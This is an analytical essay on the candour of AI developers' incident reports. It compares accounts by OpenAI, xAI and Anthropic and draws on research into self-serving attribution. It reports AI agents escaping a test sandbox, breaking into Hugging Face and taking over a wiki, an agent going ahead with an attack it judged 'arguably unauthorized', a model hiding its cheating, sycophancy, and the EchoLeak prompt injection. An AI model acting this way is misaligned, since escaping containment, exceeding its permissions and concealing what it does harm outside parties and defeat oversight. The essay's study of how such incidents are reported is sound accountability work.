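# Candour and independence in AI developers' incident reviews and safety retrospectives

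## What incident reviews and safety retrospectives are, and who writes them

When an AI system misbehaves, outsiders rarely have the logs, so the developer's account usually becomes the record of what happened. These accounts take several forms, and people use the names for them loosely.

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system, or the safeguards around it, caused harm or failed in a way that could have caused harm. If a safeguard failed but nobody was harmed, the incident was a *near miss*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that runs a public monitor of AI incidents, uses a narrower definition, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes. Under that definition, an AI incident must lead to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment, and an event that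 "could plausibly lead" to one of these is only a hazard.

How a company defines an incident matters because it may publish nothing about an event that falls outside the definition. In spring 2026, AI agents (systems that act on their own through software tools) belonging to OpenAI took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI knew about the takeover but did not disclose it. After Reuters reported it, the company said that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. European rules would not clearly have covered the episode either. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that those rules have no category for misalignment (model behaviour that departs from what developers or users intended) that does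 no measurable harm.

An *incident review*, which engineers call a postmortem, is an organisation's internal inquiry into what happened, why, and what to change. Its readers run the system and need it to be blunt. A *public incident report* is the developer's published account of one incident. Its readers are customers, injured companies, regulators, competitors and journalists. The developer wants to inform them and also to keep their goodwill, and these aims can conflict. In a *safety retrospective*, a developer publicly reviews its own safety decisions over a longer period, for readers who want to know whether its judgment deserves trust. A *risk report* is the developer's published argument about how dangerous its current models are. Regulators use it to decide what to permit, and customers use it to decide what to buy.

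Developers draw on some of these documents when writing others. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, investigations of serious incidents are one source for its risk assessments, and a serious incident can be a reason to update a model's risk report. A mistake in an incident review can therefore end up in the risk report.

### Where the practice comes from

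Hospitals have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, at which doctors present deaths and complications to their colleagues in private. In aviation, the account comes from outside the company. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which the International Civil Aviation Organization first adopted in 1951, the state where an aircraft crashes investigates, and the manufacturer contributes evidence and advisers. NASA has also collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and controllers since 1976. Ezell and colleagues describe a standard scheme for analysing aviation accidents, which has four levels of cause: the unsafe act, its preconditions, poor supervision and the habits of the organisation.

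Software engineers borrowed the word "postmortem" from medicine. In the 1990s it often meant a meeting at the end of a project, and the companies that ran large websites turned it into a written review after an outage. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, argued in a 2012 essay for reviews that do not punish the person who made the error. Google's engineers set out the format in their book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), which covers the incident, its impact, what responders did, the root causes, and the follow-up work. AI developers adopted this format but not aviation's use of an outside investigator, so the company that had the incident also writes the review.

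### How a review gets made

OpenAI has published more than most developers about its incident response procedure. The general procedure is an internal document, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which OpenAI summarises in its governance framework. OpenAI had to use the procedure in July 2026, when its models got out of their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the event and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

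Someone has to notice an incident before anyone can review it. OpenAI relies on automated monitoring, escalation by employees, user complaints, notice from regulators or the press, and its own checks of activity on and off the platform. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) requires managers to pass on employees' concerns promptly and promises staff protection from retaliation. Responders then decide whether the event qualifies as an AI safety incident and how severe it is. The most information can be lost at this step, because an event that fails triage may get no review at all. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. When a server failed a week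 later, the leaders in charge of the response did not realise that the message board existed or understand what it meant. Readers know about these missed signals because OpenAI looked for them after the damage and published them.

Responders must also preserve evidence while they are trying to stop the harm. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised server offline and saved its storage, but the rebuild that followed wiped the live message board. Routine deletion can also destroy evidence. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that approved customers of both Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage at all. Nearly two months passed between the late-May sighting and the 19 July alert that set off OpenAI's full investigation. In a commercial product, the relevant logs could have been deleted by then.

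Investigators build a timeline from the evidence, and they have to choose where it starts and who appears in it. The table of key events in the technical report begins on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the shared server. The blog post's timeline begins on 12 May, with the first message. Neither includes the late-May sighting by staff or the advice of 27 June, though the body of the technical report covers both. OpenAI did label its table "Key Technical Events", but a reader who skims it will see mostly the agents' actions and few human decisions. When outsiders review an incident, the company may choose the dates for them. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

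Investigators often need the victim's records to establish impact. OpenAI linked its own alert to the Hugging Face break-in partly because Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had just found. A summary that shortens "We found no evidence that this happened" to "this did not happen" claims more than the search established. The technical report mostly uses the more careful wording, but it doesn't name one affected company, which it calls "Organization 1".

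Under its plan, OpenAI determines "the root cause", but in the blog post it lists several causes: four patterns of misaligned behaviour, safeguards that it had not switched on for internal tests, and weak escalation of early warnings. In the technical report, OpenAI concentrates on technical lessons and leaves how it handles alignment incidents to a separate review, which was still under way at the time. When a company defers a cause to a later review, that cause can end up missing from the public record even if nobody decides to remove it.

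The framework then commits OpenAI to longer-term fixes, but it makes a written retrospective on lessons and unfinished work optional, as something OpenAI "may" produce "if needed". This would be an internal document about one incident, not a public safety retrospective. Without the internal document, it is harder to check later which fixes the company intended and which it made. OpenAI's promises after July were fairly concrete. For example, it now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

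Internal sign-off comes from people with a stake in the result. The investigation and the repairs went through OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a body of internal safety leaders, and a safety committee of the board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards. Outside lawyers also took part, with experts "retained to assist counsel". This arrangement can bring the experts' work under legal privilege, which protects certain communications with lawyers from disclosure in court. At this stage, before anyone drafts a public account, leaders can soften a finding or lawyers can confine it to a privileged document.

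The public version is usually a separate text, which communications staff edit for tone and lawyers edit for liability. OpenAI's framework doesn't cover that editing, only how the company decides whether it must, or should, tell anyone outside. The reports that European rules require go to the authorities, not the public. Small changes in wording can determine whether a company admits a fault. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its blog post of the same day it writes that they "should have". Whole kinds of evidence can also be left out. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, complains that the technical report has essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or from OpenAI's employees. The blog post quotes the models at length but not the staff.

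In September 2026 OpenAI added a faster process for reporting individual cases of misalignment. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff then assess what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives targets of six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and twelve for those needing minor investigation, with no fixed timetable for complex ones. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have counted as complex, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), so the deadlines do not cover the cases that outsiders most want to read about. The process is still an improvement on OpenAI's earlier reporting, which the company called "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted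 in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI published six reports at the launch and warned that they were neither a full list nor a guide to how often such cases occur.

### What is different about AI

Investigators of an AI incident often have a *transcript*, the record of one model run, which includes the model's actions and often the reasoning it wrote. One agent in the July incident wrote that an attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and then weighed that against its goal. A transcript is strong evidence of what information the agent had, but weaker evidence of why it acted, because, as Ezell and colleagues caution, a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its output. They also cite an experiment in which penalising a model for writing about cheating led it to hide the cheating.

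The quantity of material is also a problem. OpenAI searched millions of transcripts with automated monitors, which it had adjusted to detect the kinds of behaviour already known from the incident. These monitors should be good at finding more examples of that behaviour, but are presumably less good at finding new kinds.

An engineer can usually reproduce an ordinary software bug by repeating the inputs. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a rerun may go differently even with the same prompt, and in July the agents were also reacting to one another's messages. OpenAI later built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same cybersecurity evaluation. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses in production. The result is useful, and it also makes OpenAI's product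 look good, but it cannot establish why one particular agent acted as it did on 11 July.

The causes may lie in training done months earlier. OpenAI reviewed an earlier training run that contributed to the model chiefly responsible, and found that probing for hidden files and system settings had become more frequent and that the training had rewarded it. The company says only that this "may have contributed". It had more direct evidence about the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Even the people who trained a model can struggle to work out how training caused a problem. After an update in April 2025 made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, OpenAI suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have caused this in combination. An outsider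 without the training records could not have tested that idea.

### What a report on an AI agent needs

Ezell and colleagues start with the possible causes of an incident, which they sort into system factors (training, standing instructions, the code around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent encountered) and cognitive errors (observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act). They then ask what evidence would distinguish one cause from another. They want some of this evidence included in every incident report, and they want developers to keep the rest, which is too sensitive or bulky to publish, for investigators.

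| Evidence | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the non-sensitive parts that bear on the incident | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and anonymised identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings such as the random seed | Training and evaluation records, a log of changes for each version, secure access to the model for reconstruction |
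| Tools | Name, version, what the tool lets the agent do, what access it requires | What the agent did or tried to do with the tool, what came back, how it got access, errors |

They try the scheme on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. Researchers had shown that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak private data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public advisories describe what happened but not how. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The two failures need different repairs, and without the logs and reasoning traces, nobody outside Microsoft can judge whether the company made the right one.

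Public incident databases do not fill the gap, because they draw on news stories and voluntary submissions. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) summarises the July incident in three machine-written sentences. It names only GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas OpenAI's later report attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. Regulators could demand better evidence, though Ezell and colleagues doubt that all of them have the expertise to use it. That leaves the developers, who hold nearly everything in the table but have, in the paper's words, "poor incentives to share some of their findings externally".

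## What makes an account candid

An account is candid when its author volunteers what readers need to judge the event, including facts that reflect badly on the author. An account can be free of false statements, give a lot of information (which is what companies tend to mean by "transparency") and include an apology, but still omit the most important fact. Readers often mistake truthfulness, transparency or contrition for candour.

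An account can be accurate and detailed but still not candid if it omits facts that would change readers' conclusions. Suppose a company runs an AI assistant for a chain of pharmacies, and for nine days the assistant tells some customers the wrong dose. The company publishes a 4,000-word account in which its engineers explain, with diagrams and code, how an update corrupted a table of units, and its chief executive apologises twice. The company writes that its monitoring raised an alarm on 10 March and that engineers fixed the fault within four hours. Everything in the account is true, but it leaves out that a pharmacist emailed a warning on 3 March, and that a manager read it and decided to wait until a product launch was over. Readers will conclude that the company deals with dangerous faults in four hours, when it took a week to fix this one after the pharmacist's warning.

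A much shorter account could have been candid: "A pharmacist warned us on 3 March. We left the assistant running for another week because we didn't want to delay a launch. About 200 of the 9,000 customers who asked about doses got a wrong answer." This account has no apology and almost no technical detail, but readers can judge the company from it.

A company can withhold material and still be candid if it tells readers that something is missing and why. There are good reasons to withhold customers' conversations, or a technique that attackers could copy.

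### Eight tests

1. Who detected the problem, and when? "We identified an issue" can describe an alarm that went off within minutes or a month of customers' complaints.
2. What did staff know beforehand? If someone gave a warning and a manager overruled it, better monitoring won't fix the problem.
3. Do the numbers have denominators? Five thousand bad answers are a disaster out of ten thousand and hardly noticeable out of a billion. The period matters too, since a monthly average can hide a terrible day.
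4. Do the causes reach decisions as well as mechanisms? A line of code that dropped data is a mechanism. Someone also chose to release that code without a test that would have caught it.
5. Does the author's confidence match the evidence? Readers should be able to tell what the company confirmed from what it suspects.
6. Does the author mark omissions?
7. Are corrections visible? When a company changes its mind, as Anthropic did about the causes of its 2026 security incidents, it should point to the old statement and explain what was wrong with it.
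8. Can outsiders check the promised actions? Anyone can see whether a company publishes a document it promised. Hardly anyone can see whether it "strengthened its processes".

Failing a test doesn't prove bad faith, because honest people also slant accounts in their own favour without noticing. The tests also can't help a reader spot an undisclosed omission from the text alone. That takes another record, such as a later statement or a customer's own logs.

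### Six accounts from three developers

Records of that kind exist for failures at OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. OpenAI explained the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, and again in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. xAI made statements about its Grok chatbot in May 2025, after Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, and in July, after Grok praised Hitler. Anthropic published two postmortems on periods when its Claude models gave worse answers than usual, *A postmortem of three recent issues* in September 2025 and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* on 23 April 2026.

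| Test | OpenAI, 29 April 2025 | OpenAI, 2 May 2025 | xAI, May 2025 | xAI, July 2025 | Anthropic, September 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | No account | Staff and users, within two days of the rollout | No account | Staff, on the morning of 8 July | Users, from early August; investigation from late August | Users, from early March |
| Prior knowledge | No mention | Testers' doubts | No mention of a similar episode in February | No mention of a prompt change days earlier | An old workaround for a related bug | Tests had shown a small loss of intelligence |
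| Denominators | None for the failure | None for the failure | None | 16 hours, but no count of posts | Shares of requests and users, for one bug of three | 3% drop on one evaluation; no share of users |
| Decisions | Too much focus on short-term feedback | Launch despite the testers' doubts | Someone bypassed review; no motive | None: old code and an "unintended action" | Removal of the workaround; reliance on noisy tests | "Wrong tradeoff" on a default setting |
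| Confidence | Flat statement of cause | "Early assessment" | "Thorough investigation", without evidence | Flat denial that the model was at fault | Confirmed, likely and unreproduced effects kept apart | Flat statement that three changes explain the reports |
| Omissions marked | No | Partly: analysis unfinished | No | No | Partly: privacy rules limited the search | No |
| Corrections visible | First account | Mentions the first post, but not its gaps | First account | No reference to the statement of 8 July | Dated updates on a status page | No mention of the company's earlier defence of the setting |
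| Checkable promises | Vague | Known limitations announced with each update | Publication of Grok's prompts | Publication of the new prompt | Internal tests | Mostly internal; some public explanations |

### OpenAI and the testers' doubts

OpenAI's first post resembles the pharmacy company's report, though it is shorter. OpenAI wrote that it "fell short" and had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Nobody has shown that any sentence in the post is false, but a reader would have thought the episode was a training mistake that no one at the company had foreseen.

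Three days later OpenAI disclosed much more. Before the launch, some of its expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the company's launch checks measured it. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI launched on those results despite the testers' impressions, a decision it now called "the wrong call".

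Given that admission, readers should want OpenAI to do more than add the measurement it lacked. The company also had a warning and gave it too little weight, so it promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when the trial numbers look good.

In the second post, OpenAI still doesn't say how many testers had doubts, how large the user trial was or how much more sycophantic the model had become. It attributes the decision to "we" without specifying who made it. OpenAI also writes that the testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Only someone with the testers' notes could tell whether this is accurate or makes the warning sound weaker than it was.

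It is also unclear how much of this OpenAI volunteered. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he had criticised OpenAI's first post as "relatively thin", and compared the second to a good outage postmortem. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the first explanation "paper thin" in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. Even if criticism prompted the second post, OpenAI could have answered its critics without mentioning the testers' doubts, which were not public.

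### xAI and the published prompts

In May, after Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to a statement quoted by IT-Online. xAI gave no motive and didn't identify who had made the change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that xAI had given the same kind of explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. An unauthorised change was a reasonable explanation the first time, but by the second, readers needed to know why one person could still change a public chatbot's instructions.

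xAI did make one promise that outsiders could check, which was to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Two months later, those files helped people test its next explanation.

On 12 July xAI apologised "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior", the strongest apology in any of the six accounts. The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes its explanation that "deprecated code" had left Grok open to influence from extremist posts for 16 hours. xAI also listed the instructions it held responsible, which Willison (2025) reproduced. They included a line describing Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison didn't find that line in the history of the published prompts, so those prompts were not the full set of instructions Grok was following. His finding is consistent with xAI's account, which attributed the line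 to old code included by accident.

The files also contained an instruction that xAI had left out of its explanation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that over the 4 July weekend xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI made this change deliberately, just before the antisemitic posts. It may not have caused them, but a candid account would have mentioned it and explained why xAI had ruled it out as a cause. A version of the instruction, now limited to well-substantiated claims, was still in the revised prompt that appears in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

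The timing is also awkward for xAI, because the faulty Grok update must have stayed live for around three hours or more after staff noticed the bad responses. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* puts the update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, so its sixteen hours live ended at about 3 p.m. the next day. xAI wrote that it noticed the responses that morning and "immediately" began investigating. In an earlier statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI said it had acted after "being made aware" of the posts, and it thanked users of X. The two statements don't make clear who noticed the problem first.

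xAI was also surer about the cause than its owner seemed to be. It described the fault as "independent of the underlying language model", according to Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts*. On the same day Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in from the foundation model. Musk may have meant Grok's politics in general and not the 16 hours in question, but xAI left readers to work that out. Ha also quotes the historian Angus Johnston, who called the company's explanations "easily falsified".

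xAI did keep its May promise in the longer run. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November that the company regularly released its prompts, while Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their main models.

### Anthropic and the user's logs

Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem is most candid in its figures. One of the three bugs it covers sent some requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Anthropic could have reported only that figure, but it also disclosed that the share reached 16% in the worst hour, and that about 30% of people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. It gave no such percentages for the other two bugs.

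The postmortem also distinguishes the confirmed effects of a compiler bug from the possible ones. Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected Haiku 3.5 and considered users' complaints about Opus 3 compatible with it. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there anyway. During the incident, Anthropic posted dated updates on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), including a promise of the postmortem five days before it came out. Some users still wanted more, and Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, called the report "the minimum level of transparency".

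Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem covers three changes to Claude Code. On 4 March the company lowered the default "effort" setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for more than an hour. On 16 April it told Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions. Anthropic called the first change "the wrong tradeoff" and disclosed that its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at the new setting. This is a real admission because the company knew about the reduction when it made the change.

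Anthropic's postmortem is weaker on scale. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) credits it with covering who was affected, but the postmortem lists only products and models, with no share of users or sessions. It calls idle sessions a "corner case", but Willison (2026), in a blog note with the same title, reported having 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. One programmer's habits can't show how common the problem was, but Anthropic has the figures to do so.

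The most detailed outside evidence came from a user's logs. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, which recorded 234,760 actions between 30 January and 1 April. LeadDev attributes an analysis with the same counts to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. Until 12 February, Claude read 6.6 files per edit. That fell to 2.8 from 13 February to 7 March, and to 2.0 in the following two weeks. Over the whole period, the share of edits made to files Claude hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Most of the fall in reading therefore came before 4 March, the date of the first change in Anthropic's postmortem.

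The analysis has serious weaknesses. It covers one person's projects, Claude itself produced it, and many of the January logs are missing. The user was also running far more sessions at once by March. A script for catching lazy behaviour recorded 173 violations after 8 March and none before. But the user wrote the script because the behaviour had already started, so earlier violations may simply have gone unrecorded. The logs are good evidence that something changed for this user in February, but they do little to establish the cause.

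Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, replied to the analysis on the forum Hacker News, posting as bcherny. Cherny disputed part of it, explaining that a change which hid Claude's reasoning from users had not reduced the reasoning itself. But Cherny also named two changes that would have affected how much Claude reasoned: the lower effort setting, which Cherny defended as a "sweet spot" for most users, and "adaptive thinking", introduced on 9 February, which lets the model decide how long to reason. After reading five more transcripts, Cherny pointed to adaptive thinking as a possible cause, writing that it seemed to be allocating too little reasoning on some turns, even at high effort. Claude had done no reasoning at all on the turns where it had made things up.

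The postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking. Anthropic may have investigated it and found that it made no difference to most users, but one sentence would have been enough to say so. Without that sentence, readers can't tell whether the company ruled it out as a cause or overlooked it. Anthropic nevertheless told Nolan (2026) that it had documented the causes "in full" (*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*).

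Anthropic was also slow to volunteer what it knew. It fixed the idle-session bug on 10 April. Six days later, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that Anthropic had answered a question about the complaints by pointing to a 6 March post about the effort setting. The article doesn't mention the bug. If Anthropic gave that answer after the fix, the answer was true but not candid.

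### Detail as reputation management

A sceptic could argue that long technical postmortems are a kind of advertising. They display the company's skill to engineers, who are often its customers, and draw attention to mechanisms and away from choices. An explanation of a compiler bug will impress many readers, though few can judge it. Willison wrote of the September 2025 postmortem that Anthropic's reputation for reliability had taken "a notable hit", and he welcomed the amount of detail. That is presumably the reaction the company hoped for. Anthropic also praised its products in the April postmortem. It reported that its newest model, Opus 4.7, found the idle-session bug when engineers gave it the relevant code, and that customers would get an improved version of the company's code-review tool.

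The sceptic is right about the motive, but detail also makes an account easier to refute. Anthropic dated its three changes, so a user with logs from February could see that the dates didn't fit those logs. Willison could search for the instructions xAI blamed because the company had quoted them. If either company had written only that it had found and fixed some problems, nobody could have shown that anything was missing.

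This defence covers only the details that outsiders can check. Nobody outside Anthropic can verify the 16% figure, or the company's assurance that it never lowers quality because of demand. Nolan found that many users still suspected a shortage of computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but maintained that the problems had specific technical causes. No postmortem could settle that dispute, however long, because the evidence about motives is in internal messages. Readers should trust a detail more if an outsider could easily prove it wrong and if the author would look bad if that happened. By that standard, OpenAI's sentence about its testers deserves more trust than several pages of compiler code. Outsiders can't check it either, but OpenAI had little reason to invent something so unflattering.

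### Quality failures are easier to admit

Companies published five of these accounts under pressure from users who already knew something was wrong, and xAI's May statement followed posts that anyone on X could read. The companies would have gained little by staying silent, and admitting to a faulty product may win customers back. In the Claude Code case the remedy was also cheap, since Anthropic could reset every subscriber's usage limits and promise better tests.

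A developer has more reason to keep quiet about a safety failure than about a drop in product quality. The people at risk may not know about the failure, and they may have no records to check. After the Hugging Face break-in, ordinary users had no session files to compare with OpenAI's account. Admitting a safety failure can lead to lawsuits or regulatory action, and it can undermine what the developer has told the public about how dangerous its models are. Some of the details that would let outsiders check the account might also help an attacker. A company's good record on quality postmortems is therefore weak evidence of how it will report a safety failure.

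The GPT-4o update was both a product failure and a safety failure. OpenAI filed its second post about the update under "Product", but acknowledged in it that a sycophantic model can raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. In the post, OpenAI was candid about the launch decision, which was a question of product judgment. On safety, it did not estimate how many vulnerable people had used the model in those few days or say whether it had looked for any who came to harm.

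## How honest authors come to write self-serving accounts

The omissions in the accounts by OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic may have been deliberate, but a company can publish a self-serving account even if everyone who worked on it was trying to be accurate. In experiments, people's judgments favour the side they work for even when they are paid to be accurate and nobody on that side will see their answers. People also underestimate how biased their judgments are.

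### A slanted account with no false sentence

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that manages its customers' servers, and the agent deletes some of their backups. A neutral timeline might contain six facts:

1. On 2 June, an engineer reports that in tests the agent sometimes deletes backups to free disk space. A product manager marks the report as low priority.
2. On 9 June, the company releases the agent to 400 customers. A vice-president has switched off the step at which a person confirms each deletion, because customers in a trial asked for a faster agent.
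3. On 14 June, a customer writes that its backups have disappeared. Support staff tell the customer to check its own settings.
4. On 20 June, an automatic monitor raises an alarm. Engineers switch the confirmation step back on within two hours.
5. On 24 June, engineers search the logs for 14 to 20 June and find deletions at 31 customers. They do not search 9 to 13 June.
6. By 30 June, 20 of the 31 customers have recovered their data. The other 11 have lost some of it for good.

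The company then publishes this:

> On 20 June, our monitoring detected unexpected deletions of backup files, and our engineers put a safeguard in place within two hours. The agent had deleted the files to free disk space while running in a faster mode, which had been introduced at customers' request. We reviewed a full week of logs and found no deletions at more than 90% of customers. Most of the customers we identified have recovered their data. AI agents are a new technology, and their behaviour can be hard to predict.

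Every sentence is true.

| Fact | In the published account | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The engineer's warning | Absent | Selective scope: the story starts on 20 June |
| 2. The vice-president's decision | "a faster mode, which had been introduced at customers' request" | Missing actor: only the customers' wish remains |
| 3. The customer's email | Absent | Selective scope: the monitor seems to have found the problem first |
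| 4. The alarm and the repair | "our monitoring", "our engineers", "put a safeguard in place" | Credit for success: restoring a safeguard sounds like adding one |
| 5. The partial search | "a full week of logs", "more than 90%" | Favourable reading of evidence: five unsearched days seem clean |
| 6. The permanent losses | "Most of the customers we identified" | Selective figures: the 11 customers disappear |

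In the last sentence, the company also blames the novelty of the technology for behaviour that its own engineer had seen and reported a week before the launch.

Either a liar or an honest engineer could have written this account. The honest engineer makes choices that are each defensible but all help the company. The engineer starts on 20 June because the incident ticket opened then, and leaves out the 2 June report because it was about a test version. The engineer also leaves out the customer's email, because support staff get plenty from people who have deleted their own files, and the vice-president, to avoid embarrassing a colleague.

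### Credit for success, circumstances for failure

In psychology, an *attribution* is an explanation of why something happened. In *self-serving attribution*, people credit their successes to their own ability or effort and blame their failures on bad luck or other outside causes. Since the 1980s, researchers have looked for this habit in the letters to shareholders in companies' annual reports. They pick out each passage in which a company explains a result, then record whether the result was good or bad and whether the reason given was internal (such as a new product) or external (such as a recession).

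Meier (2012) reviewed this research in *Determinants and consequences of attribution statements on corporate financial performance outcomes*. One of the earliest studies, *Attributions in the Board Room* (Bettman and Weitz, 1983), examined 181 letters from American companies in four industries, covering 1972, a good year for the economy, and 1974, a bad one. Companies tended to explain good results by internal, lasting and controllable causes, and bad results by external, temporary and uncontrollable ones. The tendency was stronger in the bad year. Metal-mining companies were an exception. They gave external causes more than the others did for both good and bad results, which makes sense because their business depends on world metal prices.

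Staw, MacKechnie and Puffer (1983), in *The justification of organizational performance*, compared letters to shareholders from 49 companies that did extremely well in 1977 with letters from 32 that did extremely badly. They found no significant difference in how the two groups explained their results. Share prices rose more in the following month at companies whose explanations were more self-enhancing.

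Later researchers found the self-serving pattern in other countries. According to Meier, a study of 49 Brazilian companies found that managers attributed 90% of good results to internal causes and 83% of bad ones to external causes. Oversight doesn't seem to remove the bias. Another Brazilian study, of 385 management reports, found it no less common at companies with stronger corporate governance. Clapham and Schwenk (1991), in *Self-serving attributions, managerial cognition, and company performance*, found it at 20 American electricity and gas utilities, which regulators watch closely.

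In *Corporate attributions as strategic illusions of management control*, Salancik and Meindl (1984) studied 18 years of letters from 18 American companies, comparing companies with stable results to companies with volatile ones. The volatile companies claimed more responsibility for their good results, as one might expect, but also for their bad ones. Salancik and Meindl concluded that these managers lacked real control over results and wanted to look as if they had it. Blaming the economy would have meant admitting that they didn't.

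Eighteen companies is a small sample, but the finding is a useful warning that an AI developer's admission of fault can also be self-serving. When a developer writes that it mistakenly changed a setting and has now changed it back, customers conclude that the company understands and can control its model. If nobody is sure why the model misbehaved, that account is more reassuring than the truth. Readers should therefore check the evidence for the stated cause even when the company blames itself.

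### Do managers believe their own explanations?

The letters are also consistent with a more innocent explanation: managers may know more about the internal causes of success and write what they know. They make plans that they expect to succeed and know those plans in detail, so when results are good they can point to what they did. If they do the same things and results are bad, they reasonably suspect an outside cause.

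Researchers disagree about which explanation is right. Bettman and Weitz's data did not clearly favour either. Tsang (2002), in *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, repeated their study with 208 annual reports from Singapore, found the same self-serving pattern, and concluded that the informational explanation fitted it much better. Tsang suggested that culture might partly explain this, since psychologists have found that East Asians pay more attention to circumstances when they explain events. In contrast, Meier describes a Belgian study of 95 publicly listed companies and 72 unlisted ones, in which the listed companies blamed outside causes more when results were bad. This would be expected if managers write to impress an audience, because listed companies have a bigger one.

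None of these studies can settle the question, because the researchers coded what managers wrote and had no independent record of what caused the results. Some companies that blamed the economy in 1974 were presumably right.

The innocent explanation is also less convincing for an incident review than for an annual letter. A manager may have little idea why customers preferred a competitor's product, but an AI developer has access to the logs, the test results and the people who approved the launch. It can find most of the internal causes of a failure if it looks, though not always those that lie in a model's training. A developer also has more room to slant its account. Shareholders can see in the accounts that profits fell, whatever the letter says, while readers of an incident report often depend on its author to tell them how bad the incident was.

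### The same evidence, read from two sides

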